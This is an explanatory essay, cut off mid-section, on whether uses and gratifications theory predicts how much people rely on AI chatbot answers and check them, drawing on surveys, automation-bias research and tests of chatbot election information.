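# Uses and gratifications theory and people's reliance on AI chatbots for information

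## What the theory says, and what relying and checking mean

Uses and gratifications theory explains people's use of media by their motives. It holds that people deliberately choose a newspaper, television programme or website to satisfy needs such as keeping informed, relaxing or having company, and that they can say what those needs are. Communication researchers developed the theory for radio, print and television, and some now apply it to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reply to questions in ordinary language. Chatbots raise the further question of whether a person's reason for asking also predicts how far they rely on the answer and whether they check it elsewhere.

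Suppose an analyst and a commuter both ask a chatbot when all Norwegian women could first vote in national elections. The analyst needs the date for a report at work. The commuter has been watching a costume drama and has twenty minutes to fill on a train. The chatbot tells both that it was 1907, but the right answer is 1913. The mistake is easy to make because women with enough taxable income, or whose husbands had it, got the parliamentary vote in 1907.

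The analyst could miss the error and the commuter catch it, though most people would expect the reverse. The analyst may have opened the chatbot because the report is due in an hour, while the commuter is curious and has nothing else to do. The analyst also has more at stake, since a wrong date in a report can embarrass its writer, while a commuter who remembers a wrong date suffers almost no harm. So if analysts turned out to check more often than commuters, the difference in stakes might explain it just as well as the difference in motive.

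Some researchers think people's motives for using a chatbot predict both how much they rely on it and whether they check its answers. Others think trust in the chatbot and the effort of checking matter more, whatever the motive. Another argument is that the conversation itself changes what people want, which would make their initial motive a poor predictor of their behaviour by the end.

### Where the theory came from

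The theory grew out of audience studies of the 1940s. Herta Herzog interviewed women who followed daytime radio serials and reported in 1944 that they got emotional release, wishful thinking and, less expectedly, learning from them. Some listeners treated the plots as lessons in how to deal with their own families. Bernard Berelson interviewed New Yorkers during a newspaper delivery strike in 1945. Nearly everyone told him that newspapers mattered for serious information, but when people explained what they themselves missed, very few named a serious news event.

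Elihu Katz, Jay Blumler and Michael Gurevitch turned this scattered work into a framework in 1973. It has five assumptions:

1. Audience members are active: they use media with goals in mind.
2. Much of the initiative in matching a need to a medium lies with them.
3. Media compete with other ways of satisfying the same need, such as a friend or a library.
4. People know their own reasons well enough to report them to a researcher.
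5. Researchers should hold back judgements about the cultural worth of what people choose while they find out why people choose it.

*Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026), an interview study of people who use AI companions, starts from nearly the same list of assumptions. Eom and Renner see the fifth assumption as a strength, because using a theory of addiction or attachment would mean deciding in advance which part of the experience matters.

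That assumption needs more care when applied to factual answers. A researcher can study why people like a soap opera without judging its quality. But a date is true or false, and a person who accepts a wrong date can be just as satisfied as one who accepts the right one. The fourth assumption has a different problem, which Berelson had already encountered, in that people may give a respectable reason instead of their real one. Remembering why one opened a chatbot is also different from remembering how often one checked its answers.

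In the 1980s Philip Palmgreen and J. D. Rayburn separated the gratification sought, which is what a person hopes to get from a medium, from the gratification obtained, which is what the person feels they got. They then proposed a simple formula for the gratification sought:

$$GS_i = b_i \times e_i$$

Here $b_i$ is how strongly a person believes that the medium has some attribute $i$, and $e_i$ is how much the person values that attribute. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the chatbot is fast and values speed at 8 out of 10. The product is 7.2. Suppose the analyst is only 60% sure that the chatbot's dates are right and values accuracy at 9. The product is 5.4. Speed then draws the analyst to the chatbot more than accuracy does, even though the analyst values accuracy more.

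The belief that a chatbot's dates are right is very close to what other researchers call trust, so trust is already part of the theory's account of motives and is hard to separate from them. In this model, the gratifications people obtain also affect their beliefs about the medium, so an error that nobody notices leaves their belief in the chatbot's accuracy unchanged or strengthens it.

### Motives and habits

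In 1972 Denis McQuail, Blumler and Joseph Brown sorted the uses of media into diversion, personal relationships, personal identity and surveillance (keeping an eye on the world). Later lists differ mainly in wording. Three motives matter most for chatbots. People with an information motive, which news researchers still call the surveillance motive, want to learn something or keep informed. Those with an entertainment motive want amusement or a way to pass the time, and those with a social motive want company or something to share with other people.

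One person can have several of these motives at once. The commuter wants to pass the time and is also mildly curious about Norway. So survey researchers usually score each respondent on every motive instead of sorting people into types. Researchers have since drawn up motive lists for chatbots, most of them variations on these headings.

In 1984 Alan Rubin distinguished instrumental use, which is goal-directed, such as picking a programme to find something out, from ritualized use, which is habitual, such as turning the set on because it is evening. Rubin's ritualized viewers watched a lot of television and thought highly of it, while the instrumental viewers watched less and had no special regard for it. If that pattern carried over to chatbots, people who used them for information would admire them less and might be readier to doubt them. But seeking information can also become a habit.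 An analyst who has asked ChatGPT for a date two hundred times this year has both an information motive and a habit, and the theory gives no firm rule for which one determines whether the analyst checks the next answer.

Mark Levy and Sven Windahl argued that audience activity comes in degrees and can occur before, during or after exposure to a medium. Choosing a chatbot is activity before exposure, while checking its answer happens during or after it. A person can be very active in choosing a chatbot and passive from then on.

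Eom and Renner describe a 2013 extension of the theory, "U&G 2.0", in which S. Shyam Sundar and Anthony Limperos argued that features of a medium, such as its interactivity or how easy it is to move around in, can produce gratifications of their own. For example, a row of source links under an answer might reassure a reader who never opens one.

### Reliance, trust and checking

Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a chatbot's answer or acting on it. Whether this is a good idea depends on the answer.

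| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The person rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The analyst who types the chatbot's wrong date, 1907, into the report is overrelying on it. The analyst would be underrelying if the chatbot had given the correct date, 1913, and the analyst had deleted it because a colleague misremembered the year. Researchers can fill in this table only when they know the right answer, so they usually plant errors in their experiments. When a survey asks people how much they rely on ChatGPT, researchers can't tell which column the answers belong in.

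Trust is a person's general expectation that a chatbot's answers are right. In *Unpacking the dynamics of generative AI use in our daily lives*, Araujo (2026) reviews the research and uses John Lee and Katrina See's definition of trust as the judgement that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance. Some philosophers and social scientists object that people can only rely on a machine, because trust in the full sense requires someone with intentions, who could betray them. Whether or not it is called trust, a general expectation about a chatbot differs from accepting one answer, and a person can do one without the other. For example, a sceptic may accept a date from a chatbot because an error would have no consequences.

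Araujo argues more generally that the risk a person runs varies with the purpose of use, and that for entertainment it may be so small that trust hardly matters. So a low trust score would not make the commuter reject 1907, since there is so little to lose by believing it.

Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse, in which people miss the technology's benefits. Calibration is a sensible aim, but it does not protect anyone from individual errors. Suppose a chatbot gets 95 of 100 dates right, and a user expects exactly that. Accepting every answer would produce five cases of overreliance, and rejecting every answer would produce 95 cases of underreliance. The user's general level of trust cannot identify which five answers are wrong. That requires some information about the particular answer, from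 memory, from an odd detail in it, or from a check.

Araujo also doubts that a chatbot has a single level of reliability that people's trust could match. Its answers vary with the wording of the question, the language and the topic, and they change when the company introduces a new model. Strictly speaking, one might have to assess each answer for each user.

Checking means comparing a chatbot's answer with another source before accepting it. Researchers also call this verification or fact-checking. Opening a link under the answer and comparing its text with the answer counts as checking, but just noticing the link does not. Asking the same chatbot "are you sure?" doesn't count either, because it brings in no other source. Asking a second chatbot counts, but it is a weak check if both were trained on the same mistaken web pages.

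Checking and reliance are separate acts. The analyst can accept a correct date without checking it, which is lucky but is not overreliance. The analyst can also check the wrong date, 1907, against an inaccurate web page and still accept it. Checking is also hard to observe. Researchers can tell from a record of ChatGPT conversations whether a user asked for evidence, which researchers at Rutgers University found to be rare in conversations about politics, but not whether the user opened an encyclopedia in another window.

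### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly picking a likely next word, or piece of a word, given the words so far. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and then adjust it, partly according to which answers people or other programs rate highly. Much of this training rewards text that looks like a good answer. The words "Norway", "women", "vote" and "1907" appear together in many true sentences, so a false sentence that combines them can read as smoothly as a true one. A person who is unsure of a date tends to hesitate, but the model's prose may give no sign that a date is doubtful.

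Current products reduce the problem by searching the web. The software turns the user's question into one or more search queries, fetches some pages and passes their text to the model, which writes an answer with links. This helps most with recent or obscure facts. The answer can still be wrong if the page is mistaken or the model misreads it, and a link may lead to a page that does not support the sentence it is attached to.

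Not every answer comes from a search, either. *ChatGPT performs a search in 31% of prompts, new data reveals* (2025) reports a count by the marketing firm Nectiv, which ran more than 8,500 prompts from nine industries. ChatGPT searched for 59% of the prompts about local businesses and services, but only 18% of those about credit cards. Nectiv chose its prompts with marketers in mind and the products have changed since, so the 31% is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT searches in ordinary use today. The variation between topics is more useful, because it shows that a user may get a sourced answer to one question and an unsourced answer to the next, in the same confident style.

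Links affect how much effort a check takes more than whether one is needed. With a link, the analyst can reach a page about Norwegian suffrage in a few seconds instead of having to think of a source and find it. But Araujo notes that the sources named in an answer become further parties whom a user may trust or distrust. A reader might accept 1907 because the answer names a respectable publisher, without reading what the publisher wrote.

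### How much chatbot use is information-seeking

The most quoted figures come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper that Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI, Harvard and Duke published in September 2025. They had a language model sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, so that no human read them. Seeking information made up 24% of conversations, up from 14% a year earlier, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*.

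The same research also classifies messages by what the user is trying to do. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 49% of messages under "asking", 40% under "doing" and 11% under "expressing". OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines asking as seeking information or clarification, doing as wanting the chatbot to produce something or perform a task, and expressing as airing views or feelings without requesting anything. A request for advice on a sore knee counts as asking, but OpenAI files its topic under practical guidance rather than seeking information. The 49% therefore includes requests for advice, while the 24% for seeking information covers little more than looking things up.

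OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series, which draws on a million messages a month from adults with individual accounts. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reports that about one message in five in the release of 26 October 2026 was a request for information, roughly the same share as writing. OpenAI enlarged the sample and restated the earlier months, so this figure should not be read as a fall from 24%. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, points out that the new series does not match the old one. The share has risen within the new series, but by less than the 2025 paper suggested.

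Practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness, is now the largest topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it made up 28.1% of requests in September 2026, compared with 21.4% for writing. Answers to these requests contain many factual claims, about subjects such as doses, torque settings, and the causes of the First World War. Practical guidance and seeking information together account for nearly half of all requests. The data exclude company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, so they describe individuals' use of ChatGPT and understate use at work.

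Even so, work accounts for about a third of the requests (32.2%), down from just over half in July 2024. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it, and that "asking" is the largest category outside work. A real analyst might ask for two paragraphs on the history of Norwegian suffrage and never ask for the date itself. The year 1907 would then appear in the middle of the second paragraph, where it looks like part of the writing.

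Despite the contrast between the analyst and the commuter, the stakes can be low at work and high outside it. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* gives figures independent of OpenAI, from 3.4 million conversations that 65,689 American adults shared with researchers between July 2025 and June 2026. The panel is opt-in, so it may not resemble users in general. Health was the most common of 28 subjects. It was the main subject of one conversation in ten, and people asked a question in four out of five of those. Of the conversations about politics, government or law, 53% concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, documents or legal situation. People ask such questions in their own time and can lose a lot by believing a wrong answer.

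These figures classify requests and don't measure motives. The analyst and the commuter typed the same words, so the classifier would give both messages the same topic and count both as asking. A separate label for work might distinguish them, but only if something else in the conversation revealed the analyst's purpose. To learn people's motives, researchers still have to ask them, as Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch assumed was possible.

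### Choosing, believing and checking

A theory of motives might predict whether a person will choose a chatbot, believe its answer, or check it. A person can easily do one of these without the others. Someone may choose a chatbot for its speed while doubting half of what it produces. Someone who believes an answer may still check it because their employer insists. A commuter may doubt an answer without looking it up.

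Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch built their theory to explain why people choose particular media. Their scheme runs from people's needs to their expectations of different media, the media they use, the gratifications they get, and other consequences, which the three thought were perhaps mostly unintended. A false belief about Norway would be one of those other consequences, and the scheme doesn't specify when it will occur. Much of the research on people's motives for using chatbots is also limited to choice. It usually measures continuance intention, a respondent's stated plan to keep using the product, and someone with that plan could check every answer or none.

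Extending the theory from why people choose a chatbot to whether they check its answers requires more assumptions. The most important is that people who want information want it to be accurate. Often they do, but they may also want it quickly, or want just enough of it to finish a paragraph, and a questionnaire item such as "I use ChatGPT to find information" covers all of these. They must also suspect that the answer could be wrong, which fluent prose gives them little reason to do, and think that checking is worth a minute or two. A motive could make a difference at each step. For example, an analyst who wants above all to be right about Norway has a reason to take that minute. But trust, habit and the consequences of a mistake could make the same difference, and researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with a survey that measures only why people open the chatbot.

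## The case that motives predict how people use chatbot answers

A chatbot produces nothing until someone asks for something, so one long-standing objection to uses and gratifications theory has much less force when applied to chatbots. Critics object that a lot of television viewing is hardly a choice, because people leave the set on or watch what someone else in the house picked. To ask a chatbot about Norwegian suffrage, an analyst has to notice a gap in their knowledge, decide to use a chatbot to fill it, and put the question into words.

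Chatbots also have no fixed purpose. *Why do people use ChatGPT?*, a survey by Marita Skjuve and colleagues, points out that OpenAI released ChatGPT without clear guidelines on its use, so people had to work out what to use it for themselves. One person uses it as an encyclopedia and another to write silly poems. If the product doesn't determine how people use it, their motives are the obvious place to look for an explanation.

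The same reasoning applies to how people use the answers. A wrong date is useless to someone who wanted the date, but someone chatting for amusement can still enjoy the conversation. So people who want information should care more about errors and do more to catch them.

### Adding up the attributes

To compare two media, one adds up the products of belief and value in Palmgreen and Rayburn's formula over all the attributes that matter to the person:

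$$GS = \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i e_i$$

A person's values $e_i$ stay the same across media, but the beliefs $b_i$ differ, so each medium gets its own total. The example below uses invented numbers to compare a chatbot with a search engine that returns a plain list of links.

| Attribute | Value to the analyst (0–10) | Belief about the chatbot | Product | Belief about the search engine | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
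| Is fast | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| Is accurate | 9 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Gives one clear answer | 7 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Shows where its facts come from | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| **Total** | | | **20.9** | | **18.4** |

The analyst values accuracy most and thinks the search engine is more accurate, but still prefers the chatbot. The analyst's belief in the chatbot's accuracy could fall from 60% to about 32% before the two were equally appealing. Choosing a chatbot for information is therefore weak evidence that a person believes its answers.

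In research on satisfaction, too, accuracy is one consideration among several. *To Satisfy or Clarify*, a survey of Indonesian ChatGPT users in higher education, names completeness, precision, timeliness, convenience and format as the determinants of users' satisfaction with the information they get, and a false answer could do well on most of these.

In this model, a motive can affect what people do with an answer by changing the values. The commuter, who is passing the time, might value accuracy at 3 and a single clear answer at 8. An information motive should raise the value of accuracy, and an entertainment motive should lower it.

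The formula has two problems. First, a sum lets one attribute make up for another, so enough speed can compensate for poor accuracy. That is plausible for a date in a costume drama, but much less so for a drug dose, where most people would presumably want a minimum level of accuracy before they considered speed at all. Second, as AURA Lab's reference page *expectancy value theory* describes, people may not compute any such sum, in which case the formula only describes their attitudes after the fact. When Palmgreen and Rayburn tested the model in 1982, beliefs multiplied by values did predict exposure to a medium, though only indirectly, through the gratifications people sought, and exposure is very different from believing or checking information.

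### What users say they want

Researchers were listing motives for chatbot use before ChatGPT existed. In 2017, Petter Bae Brandtzaeg and Asbjørn Følstad reported that productivity was the most common motive, and that the others were entertainment, social contact and novelty. The motives reported depend a good deal on the product. In later work on voice assistants such as Alexa, social interaction came first, while users of companion chatbots such as Replika mentioned social support and help with their health.

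In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Skjuve and colleagues asked people recruited online in the UK, the US and Ireland to write a few sentences on why they used the chatbot. They received 283 responses and dropped 86, mostly from people who had barely used ChatGPT or had confused it with something else, such as a customer service chat. They sorted the remaining 197 answers into themes, and one answer could count towards several. Productivity came up in 55% of the answers and novelty in 51%. The other main themes were fun (21%), creative work (18%), learning (17%), and social interaction and support (9%).

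This list puts information under productivity, along with writing and coding, instead of giving it its own theme. Sixty-seven people mentioned information. They liked that ChatGPT understood a complicated question the first time, when a search engine might need several attempts. Thirteen people praised the quality of the information, and only five mentioned its reliability. Eight said they liked getting a single summary, and Skjuve and colleagues suggest this was because they didn't have to examine several sources. If so, this is awkward for the motive view, since those eight had an information motive but were glad not to compare sources.

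The percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because half of the respondents were trying out something new and most had used ChatGPT 20 times or fewer. More recent research describes a wider range of uses. *Information Needs and Practices Supported by ChatGPT* (2025) analyses 205 short accounts by users and finds needs from home, work and leisure, including writing, learning and simple programming. *Exploring motivations, response quality, and fit in ChatGPT-assisted information tasks* (2026) is an exploratory survey of what motivates people to use ChatGPT for information tasks, so it is closer to the analyst's case than a general list of motives is.

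The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), an interview study for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, a research organisation. In October 2025, the researchers interviewed 26 people in India and 27 in the US, all of whom used a chatbot at least weekly and followed the news at least somewhat closely. The interviewees shared their screens, talked through what they were doing and opened old conversations, so the researchers could watch some of the behaviour instead of relying on descriptions of it.

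Most of all, these people wanted information that would help them act. They asked what new visa rules or tariffs meant for their jobs, or how to respond to a government shutdown. Knowing what was going on came second and understanding it third. Wanting to feel something came last, but the researchers did not focus on emotion and had recruited people who follow the news, so this is weak evidence of how common entertainment is among chatbot users generally. The interviewees also valued speed and a clean layout, and the layout seemed to matter to them as much as the content.

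Some of the researchers' findings fit the motive view well. People dealing with visas or legal rights used a chatbot to learn the requirements, then confirmed them on government or law firm websites. One American relied fully on chatbots only for things that didn't matter much to them. But other interviewees checked an answer because it clashed with what they already thought. Most took the presence of links as proof of accuracy, and one saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

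Nearly all of these people wanted information, but they checked only some of the answers. In the interviews, checking was more directly related to the stakes and to surprise than to the information motive. A defender of the theory could reply that wanting information to act on is a different motive from wanting it for its own sake, and that lists of motives should separate the two. That seems right to the extent that people can report the difference. The theory would then no longer predict that someone who looks up an election result out of interest will check it.

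### From questionnaire items to path coefficients

Researchers can list motives from interviews and free-text answers, but they need questionnaires with fixed items to measure how strongly each motive predicts behaviour. *ChatGPT across generations* (Ju, Stewart and Park, 2026) prints the full wording of its items, so readers can follow the process from start to finish. The study surveyed 323 American adults in June and July 2023, all of whom had used AI chatbots in the previous six months.

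Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three statements were about continuing to use chatbots, and three were about social influence, such as whether people important to the respondent thought they should use chatbots. Others covered personalisation (how well answers fit the person's request) and how much the respondent valued natural conversation. Five measured trust, which included whether searches were secure and personal information stayed private, as well as whether chatbots' information was trustworthy and accurate.

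Each person's score is the average of their answers to the items. Someone who believes the chatbot's answers but worries about privacy might answer the five trust items with 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2. Their trust score would be 3.0, which looks like a lukewarm attitude.

The researchers then use Cronbach's alpha to test whether the items in a set belong together. Alpha gets closer to 1 the more consistently people who agree with one item also agree with the others. The trust items scored 0.872, well above the usual minimum of 0.70. This means people answered the items consistently, but they could have done so even if the items measured something other than trust, such as a general liking for chatbots.

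Next comes a regression, which estimates how much each score contributes to the prediction when the others stay the same. With every score in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), the result was roughly:

$$\text{continuance intention} = 0.358 \times \text{social influence} + 0.306 \times \text{personalisation} + 0.212 \times \text{trust}$$

The researchers also included conversational ability, but its effect was not statistically significant. If two people have the same scores except that one is a standard deviation higher on trust, the regression predicts that this person's continuance intention will be 0.212 standard deviations higher, or about 0.19 points on the five-point scale. Together, social influence, personalisation and trust account for 55.4% of the variance in people's continuance intention scores.

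Trust had a correlation of 0.616 with people's intention to keep using chatbots, about three times its coefficient in the regression. The coefficient is smaller because people who trusted chatbots also tended to report more social influence and better personalisation, and a regression coefficient reflects only the association that remains after accounting for the other factors. It therefore depends on which other factors the researchers measured.

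Ju and Stewart (2024), in *Empowering Users with ChatGPT and Similar Large Language Models (LLMs)*, used a related method called partial least squares structural equation modelling. Researchers draw a diagram with arrows between the factors and estimate all the arrows together. The number on each arrow, called a path coefficient, is read much like a regression coefficient. Researchers multiply the coefficients along a path to get an indirect effect. For example, if the coefficient were 0.5 from trust to satisfaction and 0.6 from satisfaction to intention, the indirect effect of trust on intention would be 0.3. Ju and Stewart found that social influence, trust, personalisation and perceived usefulness all predicted satisfaction, which in turn predicted the intention to continue.

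*Artificial intelligence (AI) powered chatbots* (2025) reports a different result for social influence, which did not significantly affect people's intention to use chatbots, although it did make them see chatbots as more useful. Like the other two papers, it describes 323 American adults, so all three probably draw on a single survey. If they do, the same people's answers led to different conclusions about social influence because the researchers modeled different relationships between the variables. The researchers also assumed which variables influence which. Each person answered only once, and the data would look much the same if satisfaction with a chatbot made people trust it rather than the reverse.

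### What the view predicts

To get a prediction about checking, one has to extend the formula from the choice of a medium to the moment when the answer is on the screen and the person can either accept it or look it up. A simple version is that a person checks when

$$(1 - b) \times e > c$$

where $b$ is the person's belief that the answer is accurate, $e$ is the value of accuracy to that person, and $c$ is the effort of checking, on the same scale as $e$. This assumes that a check would settle the matter. Suppose the analyst and the commuter are both 60% sure of the answer and a check costs 2. For the analyst, the left-hand side is 0.4 × 9, or 3.6, so the analyst checks. For the commuter it is 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, so the commuter doesn't.

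If motives work in this way, the view has to predict the following:

- People with a stronger information motive rely on chatbots for more of their facts.
- They also check a larger share of the answers they get.
- People with an entertainment motive check a smaller share, because an error costs them little.
- People with a social motive also check a smaller share, since going off to look something up interrupts the company they came for.

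The first two predictions are compatible. One person could get most of their facts from a chatbot and still check one in three of them elsewhere, while another might ask for few facts and check none.

A fair test of whether motives affect how much people check answers must compare people who received the same sort of factual answer. Many of the people who told Skjuve and colleagues that they used ChatGPT for fun wanted things like poems and funny replies, which contain little to check. A survey comparing these users with information seekers would find that they checked less, even if motives had no effect.

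The rule also shows how the view could fail. If the analyst becomes 90% sure of the chatbot's answers, the left-hand side falls to 0.9 and the analyst stops checking, even though their motive hasn't changed. Motives will predict checking well only if people differ a lot in how much they value accuracy, compared with how much they differ in trust and in the effort checking takes.

Motives can also affect the effort side. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) examined young adults' dependence on AI chatbots and found that only four of 20 motivations for using them were significantly related to dependence. One of the four was wanting help and an easier life, and the study identifies reducing effort as a theme among the motivations that dependent participants agreed with. Dependence is not the same as accepting wrong answers. But someone who wants information and wants it without effort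 has a high $e$ and a high $c$, and we can't use the theory to predict what this person will do unless we know which is larger.

### Intention, use and checking

The main objection to this case is that the studies behind it usually measure satisfaction or intention rather than whether people check chatbot answers, and this has not changed much since 2023. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026), for example, uses questionnaire responses from 229 undergraduates to explain behavioural intention, with four items for each factor.

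In one early survey, intention to use ChatGPT only weakly predicted even a simple measure of behaviour, how often people said they used it. Choudhury and Shamszare (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of User Trust on the Adoption and Use of ChatGPT*, surveyed 607 American adults who used ChatGPT at least once a month. The survey measured trust in ChatGPT with seven items, intention to use it with three, and frequency of use with one. Trust explained 50.5% of the variance in intention, but trust and intention together explained only 9.8% of the variance in reported use.

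The first figure is probably too high, because the survey's questions about trust and intention may partly measure the same attitude. One intention item asks whether people are willing to make decisions based on ChatGPT's recommendations, and Choudhury and Shamszare define trust as a willingness to take chances on those recommendations. A standard test of whether two sets of items measure different things gave 0.896, just under the limit of 0.90. A result of 1 would mean that the two sets can't be told apart.

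The second figure may be too low. It depends on a single question with four possible answers, and the sample excluded people who used ChatGPT less than once a month, both of which make any relationship harder to detect. Even so, intention, the outcome that most of these studies rely on, added little to the prediction of how often people reported using ChatGPT. Its path coefficient for reported use was 0.114, compared with 0.221 for the direct path from trust. Multiplying the coefficient from trust to intention (0.711) by the one from intention to use gives an indirect effect of about 0.08.

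Choudhury and Shamszare also asked people what they mainly used ChatGPT for, and 36% chose information and 33% chose entertainment. Their model includes only trust, intention and use, so it cannot show whether people who used ChatGPT for information trusted it more or less than people who used it for entertainment.

Another part of the objection is that some of the factors studied are not motives. Ju and Stewart call trust a motivational factor, but people don't open a chatbot in order to trust it. Trust, usefulness and personalisation are beliefs about the product, and social influence is pressure from other people. None of them is a reason for use in the sense that wanting information or company is. *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023), which compares the two as search tools, also combines a general expectation and the resulting behaviour in a single score, because its trust items include "I fully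 rely on the answers".

Defenders of the motive view can fairly answer that the formula already includes belief in a chatbot's accuracy. But if trust counts as a motive, a finding that trust predicts reliance supports the motive view and its rival equally. Supporting the motive view over its rival requires evidence that, among people who trust a chatbot equally, those who value accuracy more also check its answers more.

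*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) provides some evidence from behaviour. It analyses 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates donated from more than a year of ordinary use. Goal-driven tasks, such as writing code or applying a theory, predicted that students would keep using ChatGPT, so the purposes that appear in people's messages do predict some of their behaviour. The strongest predictor of increased engagement was an apology from ChatGPT, which the study explains as the reward of having a problem acknowledged and repaired. Some of these students had presumably objected to an answer and then used ChatGPT more. Similarly, well over half of Barchas-Lichtenstein and colleagues' interviewees remembered getting wrong information, and none had given up chatbots because of it. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that people accept the answers they get.

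Du (2026), in *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention*, surveyed 432 students and found that protection motivation, the wish to guard oneself against a threat, predicted their intention to verify AI-generated content. This outcome is close to checking, but it is still an intention. Protection motivation also differs from the motives usually listed, because people may want to avoid errors whatever their reason for using a chatbot.

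*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) surveys people on how often they take particular steps to verify an answer and what prompts them to do so. In the previous 30 days, 81% of respondents reported coming across inaccurate information from a chatbot, although 27% said this happened only rarely. Most respondents therefore had some reason to doubt later answers.

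## The case that trust and effort decide, whatever the motive

A person can badly want a true answer, know that chatbots make mistakes, and still accept a chatbot's answer because it looks good enough and checking it would take time. Researchers who study how people work with automated systems described this behaviour long before ChatGPT, often in people with strong reasons to want the right answer. On this view, whether people check an answer depends on how likely it seems to be right and how much effort checking takes, and their reason for asking has little further effect.

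### Good enough answers

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Students who had a very reliable but imperfect computerised aid missed events it failed to point out. They also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though other instruments that never failed contradicted it. Students without the aid did better at monitoring. Relying on an aid in this way is usually called automation bias. Saving time can't fully explain it, because looking at another instrument takes a second or two.

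Part of the explanation is that someone with several things to do will watch a system less closely the longer it has worked well, which is usually a sensible use of their attention. Another part is what Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets one's standards instead of looking for the best one. A chatbot's answer meets nearly every standard that a reader can apply just by looking at it. It is on topic, it reads well, and it may come with links, but the reader can't tell by looking whether it is true. An analyst with a strong information motive might demand a fuller and clearer answer than a commuter would, and still be just as satisfied with a false one.

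### When a check is worth the effort

This view can be written as a decision rule. A person checks when

$$p \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of an error as the person sees it, $L$ is what a mistake would cost them, and $c$ is the cost of checking. The rule for the motive view has the same form, with $1 - b$ in place of $p$ and $e$ in place of $L$. The two views disagree about where the numbers come from. If motives decide, the reason for asking determines how much accuracy is worth. If trust and effort decide, its worth depends on the consequences of a mistake, and these vary enormously between questions that people ask from the same motive. Someone who wants to know when a pharmacy closes and someone who wants to know the maximum dose of a painkiller both have an information motive.

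The harm of a wrong answer and the effort of checking it can both be measured in minutes. Suppose the commuter would give up two minutes to avoid believing the wrong date for Norwegian suffrage, and looking it up takes one minute. Now suppose an American voter asks a chatbot for the deadline to register. The voter would give up five hours to avoid missing the election, and finding the deadline on the county election office's website takes five minutes.

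| | Cost of a mistake | Cost of a check | Check if the chance of error is above | Expected cost of not checking at 1% | Expected cost of not checking at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commuter's date** | 2 min | 1 min | 50% | 0.02 min | 0.28 min |
| **Voter's deadline** | 300 min | 5 min | 1.7% | 3 min | 42 min |

The commuter has no reason to check the chatbot's answer at an error rate of either 1% or 14%. The voter should check it at 14%, but will not bother if they believe the rate is 1%. Two voters who want the right deadline equally could behave differently only because they disagree about how often chatbots are wrong.

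The 14% comes from a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the test for NPR. The consultancy Dewey Square Group ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The project covers 151,872 answers so far, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports that in the October results 13.9% of answers to questions about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

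The lower figure, 5.9%, is fairer to use here because a harmless error doesn't make anyone lose their vote. Even at that rate, a voter who skips the five-minute check because they believe the rate is 1% takes on an expected loss of about 18 minutes, more than three times the time saved.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), reports a higher rate, with 29% of answers to general questions in English incomplete, inaccurate or outdated in its tests. It also found that 12% could have misled people in a way that affected their ability to vote. Two answers from the model Muse Spark gave the wrong date for election day.

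A voter could arrive at the 1% figure through experience. Suppose 14% of a chatbot's answers contain an error and the voter notices one error in ten. The voter would then see errors in only 1.4% of answers. More use doesn't correct this estimate, because the voter still misses most errors. Many people, including most respondents to *When Should I Trust This?*, know that chatbots make mistakes, but it is much harder to learn from experience how often.

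The rule can explain almost any behaviour after the fact, because we can always assume that a person who didn't check found it too much trouble. To be useful, it has to predict when behaviour will change. It predicts that people with the same motive will check more when an answer looks more doubtful, when checking gets easier, or when a mistake would have worse consequences. The main experiments focus on how doubtful an answer looks.

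### Experiments with wrong answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer from memory. Everyone could use any source they liked. One group had no AI, while the other three also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A". Microsoft's Copilot had given these answers in July 2023, and the researchers edited them lightly. They chose the questions so that four of the answers were right and four were wrong.

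In one of the AI groups, all the answers were plain. In the other two, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

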